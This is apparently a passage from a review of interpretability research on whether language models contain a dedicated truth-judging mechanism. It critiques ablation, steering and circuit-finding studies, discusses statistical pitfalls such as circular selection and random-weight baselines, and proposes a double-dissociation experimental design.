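In Gemma-3-12B, the shared part includes three heads, all in the last three layers. Feldhus and colleagues describe an evaluation stage followed by a format-specific stage, but on the grammar task, eight of the nine heads used only for ratings are in layers 6 to 26, well before the shared heads. According to their analysis, the three shared heads mainly move information from the end of the instruction to the token where the answer appears. They may therefore only pass on a judgement computed elsewhere, perhaps in the feed-forward blocks.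 The order of the heads conflicts less with the two-stage description on the similarity task, where other shared heads appear from layer 20 onwards.

### Moving a verdict between formats

If the shared parts hold a verdict that doesn't depend on the format, it should be possible to move that verdict from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared parts' activations while a model gave a text a high rating. They then inserted these activations into a run with a yes-or-no prompt (or its equivalent) in which the model would otherwise have given a negative answer. This table shows how often the answer became positive:

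| Model | Grammar | Similarity | One statement follows from another | Helpful response | Positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | – | 4.2% | 22.2%* | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7%* | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3%* | 1.1% |

(An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.)

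The result for Qwen2.5-7B is impressive, especially because the model always replied with a label and never with the number 5. Most transfers failed in the other models. Across the whole table, 11 of the 24 combinations changed fewer than 10% of the answers.

Feldhus and colleagues wrote that the transfer should have no effect if the late, format-specific parts do the judging. When it had little effect, they mostly concluded instead that the verdict was present but the late parts had not used it. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that the shared parts' activations are themselves specific to a format. If a successful transfer supports the Latent Evaluator and a failed one shows only that the formatter is selective, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

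They defend their reading with a steering experiment. They calculated the average difference in the shared parts' activations between texts with high and low ratings on one task, then added twice that difference to the activations while the model rated texts on another task. When the difference came from grammar ratings, Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for whether one statement follows from another rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, adding random vectors of the same size lowered the ratings, so the direction of the added vector mattered.

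A difference vector taken from yes-or-no judgements of similarity did not raise similarity ratings, even though the task was the same. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. Steering had worked between different tasks in the same format, but it failed here, where only the format changed. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute the failure to the formatters. It seems at least as plausible that a vector taken from ratings pushes the model towards the number 5, which every rating prompt offers. That would mean much of what they steer belongs to the answer format.

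Transferring verdicts in the opposite direction, from a label to a rating, also had little effect. In 22 of 24 combinations, fewer than 7% of low ratings rose to 4 or 5. For grammar in Qwen2.5-7B, where the original transfer had worked on every pair, inserting a positive verdict lowered the expected rating by 0.64.

### Checking facts without the shared evaluator

The Latent Evaluator might still be the system people have in mind when they say models judge truth. When Feldhus and colleagues translated the activations of the shared parts into words, the highest-scoring words included "confirm", "verify" and "validate". They treat this as supporting evidence only, because a model does not necessarily use what researchers can read from its activations.

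A better test comes from CREAK, a dataset of claims about people, places and things. The prompt gives a claim and asks, "Is this claim true or false?" This is truth judgement in the ordinary sense. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take an unstated step of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Feldhus and colleagues combined the Latent Evaluators for grammar, similarity and whether one statement follows from another, set those parts to zero, and tested the models on both datasets. As a control, they zeroed equally many random heads and blocks, three times over. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

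| Model | Parts zeroed | CREAK, normal | CREAK, evaluator zeroed | CREAK, random parts zeroed | StrategyQA, normal | StrategyQA, evaluator zeroed | StrategyQA, random parts zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 blocks | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 66.5 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 blocks | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 blocks | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
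| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 blocks | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 blocks | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 48.8 |

Removing nearly a third of Qwen2.5-7B's feed-forward blocks did not measurably reduce its ability to tell true claims from false ones. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 claims and a standard error of almost three points, so the small rise in its score is within the noise. This model is also the strongest candidate for having a shared evaluator, because transfer between formats worked best in it, but it can check facts without that evaluator.

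The way Feldhus and colleagues identified the evaluator helps explain this. They kept only the parts of the model that several judgements about a text have in common. A model can judge from the text alone whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same, but to judge a claim in CREAK it has to compare the text with something it learned in training. A part that makes this comparison could easily be missing from the set they kept. A model may therefore have shared machinery for assessing text and use something else to verify facts.

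Llama-3.1-8B's results on CREAK can't show whether the evaluator matters more for that task than other parts of the model do. Removing the evaluator lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 47.5%, but random removal lowered it to 48.7%, and guessing on a true-or-false question gives about 50%. Because random removal already reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, the drop isn't a clear counterexample, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is unimportant either.

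The same damaged model still scored 61.5% on StrategyQA, so it could apparently read a question and answer yes or no. It may have lost the ability to check claims, or only the ability to use the words "true" and "false". Asking it to rate the same claims from 1 to 5 would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study changed the format only for its own five judgements.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that, in four of the five models, removing the evaluator destroys judgement but harms knowledge less than random removal does. They tested the two halves of this conclusion with different interventions. For the knowledge results in the table, they set whole heads and blocks to zero. For judgement, they replaced the values on individual connections with values from a text whose correct verdict is the opposite, which also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In the study of 46 tasks,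 values from an altered prompt did about five times as much damage to formal reasoning as zeros did. The experiment on judgement also leaves out Llama, one of the four models the conclusion covers.

### The exception that the table only partly supports

Feldhus and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B is the only model in which removing the evaluator harms "verification probes" much more than removing random parts does. But in their table, the model did slightly better on CREAK and StrategyQA without the evaluator than without random parts. The harm was on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, where accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removal. Accuracy on abstract algebra and physics both fell to 22%, compared with about 28% after random removal. The researchers count MMLU as verification in an appendix because the model has to decide which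 answer is more correct, but in the table's caption they use "factual verification" for CREAK and StrategyQA.

Zeroing only the three shared heads lowered the model's score on each MMLU subject by 14 to 18 points but left its scores on CREAK (78%) and StrategyQA (64%) almost unchanged. One explanation is that the heads help the model choose among several answers. If the study presented MMLU in the usual way, with letters from A to D, the heads might resemble the ones that select a letter in Olmo, which also operate near the end of the network and move information to the token where the answer appears. The score of 18% fits this explanation fairly well, since it is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong with the replies themselves.

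To separate knowledge from judgement, Feldhus and colleagues then used PopQA, a set of facts that they turned into unfinished sentences such as "The capital of X is". The model only has to produce the next word, so there is no claim to verify. The figures are again percentages:

| Model | Normal | Evaluator zeroed | Random parts zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
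| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

In both Gemma models, removing the evaluator reduced recall by 13 to 16 points more than random removal did, so the "evaluator" in those models includes feed-forward blocks that help with facts. Feldhus and colleagues' claim that recall doesn't pass through the evaluator in the Qwen and Llama models is too strong for the two smaller ones. Qwen2.5-7B lost nine-tenths of its recall, and random removal did no worse only because there was little recall left to lose.

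Without the evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B could complete hardly any of the factual sentences from PopQA, yet it judged 84% of the claims from CREAK correctly. This is surprising if checking a claim means recalling the fact and then comparing it with the claim. CREAK may cover more familiar facts than PopQA. It may also be easier to reject a wrong answer than to produce the right one. To reject "Paris is in Japan", a model only has to detect that Paris and Japan don't belong together, which it can do without retrieving "France".

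Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for CREAK and StrategyQA themselves, in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how much of the Latent Evaluator each circuit contained. They call these "factual-recall" circuits, although CREAK asks for a verdict. The ranges cover two sample sizes and two circuit sizes, and a random selection would contain about 5%:

| Circuit | Share of the evaluator in Gemma-3-12B | Share of the evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B |
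|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 71% to 92% | 36% to 64% |
| StrategyQA | 53% to 94% | 76% to 90% |

On CREAK, these circuits capture most of the evaluator in Gemma-3-12B and far less of it in Qwen2.5-7B, whatever the settings. On StrategyQA, Qwen has the higher share in three of the four settings. The appendix therefore limits the contrast to claim verification, although the main text states it without that limit.

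Even the CREAK result is hard to reconcile with the ablation. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuit for checking claims contains most of the evaluator, but zeroing the evaluator lowered the score on those claims by only one point. Other parts of the model may have taken over. In experiments by Hochman and colleagues, a second set of layers could often supply the same fact.

The two experiments also seem to use different sets of parts. The zeroed evaluator in Gemma-3-12B has seven parts, so the share of them in any circuit must be a multiple of one-seventh, such as 86% or 100%. The appendix reports shares like 91.9%, which requires a set of at least 37 parts. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about the seven parts that the researchers removed.

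### Separating recall from reasoning

Recall might be easier to separate from reasoning than from judgement. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. The recall questions are of the kind "What is the capital of France?" The reasoning tasks include puzzles in which the model works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences, and questions that supply the facts. In one of these questions, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

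Researchers looked for layers, heads and neurons whose activity differed between recall and reasoning tasks, then disabled them. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered it by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Disabling random parts lowered it by 2% on both.

This is the right pattern, but there were only 30 questions of each kind. If the figures are percentage points, each of the two large effects is a difference of four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the methods section describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The two kinds of prompt also look so different that 74% of the attention heads responded more strongly to one than to the other. With so many heads counted as specialised, many are probably responding to the text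 of the prompt rather than to the kind of thinking it requires.

Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and late layers handle reasoning. Their table of the layers with the most consistent preference fits this conclusion poorly. It lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and its 15 layers for recall include 17, 19 and 25.

A claim about two stages can also come from how researchers group layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies recall in a model that fills in the missing parts of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, recall seemed to depend on two groups of layers, 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When they removed one layer at a time, the later group no longer stood out, because its effect had been the sum of many small, redundant contributions.

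The results confirmed the early site's role, but only when its parts were restored as a group. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together had an effect of 0.94, about as much as restoring the whole network. The attention in layer 0 had an effect of 0.24 on its own, and the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78. The model needed both, probably because the feed-forward blocks use the output of the first attention layer to look up the fact. An experiment that removes single parts could miss this, since no feed-forward block had an effect above about 0.03 by itself.

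### Same statement, different question

Researchers can also keep the statement and the answer words the same and change only the question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) uses prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false, because the question is about what the speaker believes. A model that answers no may have judged whether X is true instead.

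The study measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token that went to the words of X. In all ten models, this share was higher on questions with a false X that the model got wrong than on those it got right. The difference was significant in nine of them, with or without accounting for the length of X. That would fit a model that checks the claim when it should be reporting a belief, although attention is not proof of influence. The measurement averages over every head in every layer, so it can't show that any particular part does the checking.

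*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating a part of the model that checks solutions, though for arithmetic rather than facts about the world. The researchers gave four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models had to say whether each solution was valid. Using only examples that the models classified correctly, the researchers traced the circuits for spotting errors in the sum and in the final answer.

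Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on each type of problem. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits for the two kinds of error were nearly the same, and the larger one contained 92% of the smaller one's connections. An important component was a group of attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call "consistency heads". They compare the number in the sum with the number in the final answer. By changing the activations of a few of these heads, the researchers could control the model's verdict.

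The models compute sums mainly in layers above the consistency heads. Calculating and checking therefore use largely different parts, even for the same sum, and this is probably the clearest case of a separate mechanism for a verdict. But it is a poor model for a truth system because it works by comparing two numbers on the page. This catches an error in one of the numbers but not a mistake repeated in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." It also can't check the bare statement "5 + 8 = 16", which contains no second result to compare.

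The models had the correct sum available, but only in layers after those that do the checking. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from the higher layers to the residual stream in lower ones, the models became much better at finding errors.

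## Ruling out chance findings, circular selection and general damage

A language model has so many neurons that a search for the ones involved in judging truth will always turn up some that look promising. Among the 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 23,000 even if none had anything to do with truth. Before a set of parts can count as a truth system, it has to pass several checks, which catch different errors:

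| Check | Error it catches | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data that played no part in the selection | Chance fluctuations look like an effect | The effect shrinks or vanishes on new questions |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network | The signal comes from the words, not from anything the model learned | The untrained copy does about as well |
| Search again with another method | One of many adequate circuits passes for the only one | The second search finds different parts that work equally well |
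| Remove parts together as well as singly | A backup hides a part's role | Single removals do little, but joint removal does a lot |
| Rank units by their effect as well as by their activity | A unit carries information that the model doesn't use | The two rankings put different units at the top |
| Test cases where rival descriptions predict different results | The name given to a part doesn't match its role | Removing the part changes answers that the name says it shouldn't |
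| Remove other sets of parts and test a matched control task | General damage looks like selective damage | The control task suffers as much as the truth task |

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists have studied the first of these errors in detail, because a brain scan also produces far more measurements than anyone can report. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls it "double dipping", meaning that researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and then to test it.

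They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) that responded differently in any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It seemed to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy.

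The classifier did just as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. Splitting the data into halves had not prevented this, because they had used both halves to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy in identifying the kind of object fell to about 75%, and accuracy in identifying the kind of judgement fell to chance.

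Their other example is closer to the question of whether a part is selective for truth. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The region was significantly more active in A in 20 of 100 simulations. A sound test would give about five such false positives. Some voxels at the edge of the region were included partly because random noise raised their activity in A.

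The same thing could happen with a model. Suppose some neurons matter equally for judging truth and for judging grammar. If researchers select them for their effect on truth questions and then reuse those questions to compare the two tasks, the neurons will appear to matter more for truth.

Sorting units by their starting values has a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an experiment in which brain cells as a group do not respond to a treatment, but researchers then split them by their earlier activity. Activity seems to rise in the cells that started low and fall in the others, which can happen just because extreme values tend not to repeat.

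Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They don't think the main claims of all 57 papers are wrong, since some of the distortions may be small or affect only a side result.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem from the results alone. Some studies reported correlations of up to 0.96 between brain activity and a personality trait. But two noisy measurements cannot be expected to correlate that strongly, even if the things they measure correspond perfectly:

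highest expected correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for scans, the highest correlation to expect between them is about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 such articles had been calculated and received replies about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

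Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Strict thresholds reduce false alarms, but with 16 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 0.001 level, so every significant correlation will look large, whatever its true size. Measuring the effect again on new data corrects for this too.

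Li and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on all 790 questions, including the ones they had used to shortlist and tune their truth neurons. Some of the 19 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost on TruthfulQA could therefore come from the selection. Its smaller losses on TriviaQA and MMLU are less open to this objection. Han and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their 46-task study by testing each task's neurons on other tasks.

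### Signals in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to predict the emotions, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks often produce similar false findings. It treats a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as the equivalent of the salmon.

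In one example, a probe trained on the activations of an untrained BERT model distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to appear in negative reviews.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

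p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test doesn't need many copies.

When the paper applied this test to film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the copies.

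Some findings pass this test. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the vectors that enter the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after random layers had processed those vectors. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers. So the model had learned something about location, although much of the information the probes could use was present before the first layer.

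Truth probes need the same comparison. Azaria and Mitchell's test with shuffled labels ruled out plain memorisation, but training their classifier on activations from an untrained copy of the same language model would show how much of its accuracy came from the words alone. It also helps to use each city and each country equally often in true and false sentences, so that individual words reveal little about which sentences are true.

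Ablation results have to be compared with the effect of removing other parts of the trained model. Untrained copies can't serve as a baseline because they already answer at chance, so ablation can't lower their accuracy.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

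They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, then tried to explain each one as a series of logical steps. XOR can be described as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the neurons' activations often fitted several descriptions. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average.

Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by an unnecessary connection, so the 85 circuits are not 85 independent mechanisms. But more than one explanation remained even when only the smallest circuits were kept. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, up to about four functions. Language models are very large but also learn many functions, so it is hard to predict how many explanations they would have. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy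 networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

A study of larger models suggests that it doesn't disappear entirely. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a short record containing a website's name and its IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, and had them copy one of the two. The researchers used two methods to find the attention heads responsible. One mainly tested heads individually, and the other built up a group by repeatedly adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. In every model, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets was only 0.12 to 0.20, but removing either set did equal damage.

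This weakens any argument based on low overlap between circuits. Even if one search finds a circuit for judging truth that shares few parts with the circuit for judging grammar, another search might find an equally good truth circuit that shares many. Researchers should repeat the search with a different method and different examples, and report how much the resulting circuits overlap.

### Backups that hide a part's role

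Ablation can also miss parts that a model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

| Parts removed | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them. Setting either part to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which reveals each part's role separately.

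The paper describes cases in real networks where redundant pathways make up for an ablation. It calls this the "hydra effect", a term from McGrath and colleagues (2023). The second set of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts may be such a backup.

Backup components can also make a shared component look selective. Suppose a model uses one head to judge both truth and grammar, but another head can take over for grammar if the first is removed. Removing the first head then harms only truth judgements, even though both tasks normally use it. To check for this, researchers can have the model judge a sentence's grammar while replacing the head's output with its output from a sentence with the opposite grammar verdict. If the model's answer changes, the head is not selective for truth.

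### Neurons that carry a signal and neurons that have an effect

Kadir and colleagues also looked for the most important single neuron within the heads they had selected. By "neuron" they mean one number in a head's output, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. They ranked these numbers in two ways. The causal ranking measures how much the model's confidence in the correct answer y falls when they set the number to zero:

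effect = log P(y) − log P(y with the neuron at zero)

The correlational ranking doesn't interfere with the model. It measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a prompt asks for information from a record or poses an unrelated arithmetic question:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y | b)

Here Y is the kind of prompt, H is the uncertainty about it in bits, and b is one of eight activation ranges. If the two kinds are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. The information gain is then 1 bit for a neuron that is always high for one kind and low for the other, and zero for an irrelevant neuron.

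The two rankings chose the same neuron in only one of the five models. The table also shows how well the top neuron in the causal ranking could detect prompts that required retrieval, on the original kind of data and on records from another source mixed with trivia questions:

| Model | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
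| Qwen3-8B | Different neurons in one head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Neurons in different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Different neurons in one head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Different neurons in one head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The neuron was close to useless on the new data, even where both rankings agreed and it had worked perfectly on the original data. Detectors that used whole heads still had an AUC of at least 0.971 on the new data.

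The rankings may disagree less than they seem to. If several neurons are almost equally important, a little noise can change which one comes first, and Kadir and colleagues ran the procedure only once per model. The correlational ranking also compares prompts that contain a record with prompts that don't, so it could give high ranks to neurons that respond to the record's presence but play no part in copying from it.

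Gao and colleagues found their H-Neurons with a correlational method, and Li and colleagues found their truth neurons with a causal one. The evidence for each set would be stronger if the other method also identified the same neurons.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

An earlier dispute shows what can go wrong when researchers name neurons after the task they used to find them. Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in a few "knowledge neurons" in its feed-forward blocks. They found these neurons with integrated gradients, and setting the neurons' activations to zero made the correct answer less probable.

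In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They kept neurons whose attribution score was at least 20% of the highest on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remained. Li and colleagues' procedure for finding truth neurons is very similar.

In BERT, the method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The second neuron appeared in every set of neurons that Niu and colleagues found for a plural pair, such as "those horses". When they set it to zero, other plural words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely. On this evidence, "plural neuron" describes it as well as "knowledge neuron" does.

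But the word "scattered" became less likely too. It occurs more often with plural nouns, but grammar also allows singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect reflects which words tend to appear together, not the rule of grammar. They could tell only because the two explanations predict different results for "scattered".

The neurons also had little influence on the model's final choices. Suppressing them changed at most 5.2% of its answers on the grammar tests. In earlier evaluations of two other models, the same kind of edit succeeded on 2% to 48% of facts. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rest of the model determines the answer, although backup neurons would also explain it.

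They then tested ROME, a stronger method that changes the weights of a feed-forward block instead of silencing neurons. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", the model still completed the prompt with "dentist" when "tooth pain" replaced "toothache". An edit to the model's knowledge of toothache should have changed both completions.

Niu and colleagues go too far when they suggest that facts and grammar share a mechanism because their neurons lie in the same layers. In the 46-task study, different kinds of task used largely different neurons within the same layers. Niu and colleagues' results also don't rule out neurons specific to facts. The safer conclusion is that the method will find a few influential neurons for almost any consistent contrast, so finding some doesn't justify naming them after that contrast.

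The label "truth neuron" needs the same kind of test. For example, if silencing the neurons makes a model less likely to endorse popular falsehoods, they probably make it more likely to endorse any claim that sounds plausible, whether or not it is true.

### A design that could settle the question

The most direct test would use the same statements with two different questions. For "The city of Paris is in France", the truth question would be "Is this true?" and the control question might be "Is the country's name longer than the city's?" Both take a yes-or-no answer. The researchers would choose the statements so that the two answers are unrelated, and adjust the lengths of the names until the model finds both questions equally hard. The experiment would then have these steps:

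1. Use one group of statements to select two sets of parts, T for the truth question and C for the control question, with the same method and the same number of parts.
2. Fix all the settings before testing.
3. Remove T, then C, and measure accuracy on both questions with new statements.
4. Do the same with at least 100 random sets that match T and C in size, type of part and layer.
5. Test T on other kinds of truth, such as sums, negations and scientific facts, each with its own control question.
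6. Repeat the whole procedure in several models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model normally gets 80% right on both questions:

| Parts removed | Truth question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set T | 60% | 75% |
| Set C | 76% | 58% |

Removing T costs 20 points on truth and 5 on the control. Removing C costs 4 points on truth and 22 on the control. This is a double dissociation, and its size is the interaction:

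(20 − 5) + (22 − 4) = 33 points

Guessing gives 50%, so the model can lose only 30 points on each question. T therefore removes two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy on truth (20/30) but only one-sixth on the control (5/30). The two questions also need to be equally hard, because if the model started at 55% on the control, it could lose only 5 points there before it was guessing, and almost any damage would look selective for truth.

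Two other patterns would have a different meaning, even though T takes truth judgement down to 60% in all three:

| Pattern | T removed: truth | T removed: control | C removed: truth | C removed: control | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | 60% | 75% | 76% | 58% | 33 points |
| General damage | 60% | 61% | 62% | 60% | 3 points |
| Truth question more fragile | 60% | 75% | 62% | 76% | 1 point |

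In the second row, removing either set harms performance on both questions about equally, so the model probably needs both sets for reading or for answering questions in general. In the third row, the results for T, viewed alone, look exactly like those of a selective part. Only the results for C show that performance on the truth question falls more whichever set the researchers remove.

Researchers should report more than the interaction. If ablating T lowered the truth score by 30 points and the control score by none, while ablating C lowered each by 5 points, the interaction would be 30, but C would not be selective at all. The extra loss on truth from ablating T and the extra loss on the control from ablating C both have to be clearly above zero and larger than the differences for the random sets.

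The number of questions also matters. With 400 separate questions per score, the 33-point interaction would have a standard error of about 5 points. With 30 questions, the number Fartale and colleagues had for each kind of task, the standard error would be about 17 points, and the result would be barely significant.

Even a clear double dissociation would leave some explanations open. The control question can be answered without information about where Paris is, so T could be the model's memory for such facts. Unfinished sentences such as "The city of Paris is in" would test for this. Any yes-or-no question, including the one about the lengths of the names, can also be rephrased as a question about truth. The design therefore tests for parts that check statements against the model's stored information about the world, which is narrower than a system for every use of the word "true". Step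 5 would show whether such parts are general as well as selective.

Existing experiments include some elements of this design. Kadir et al. required each head to matter more for copying from the record than for three control questions, two of which used the same record. Fartale et al. report a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. Feldhus et al. and Li et al. compared their chosen model parts with random ones, but neither group asked a control question about the same statements.
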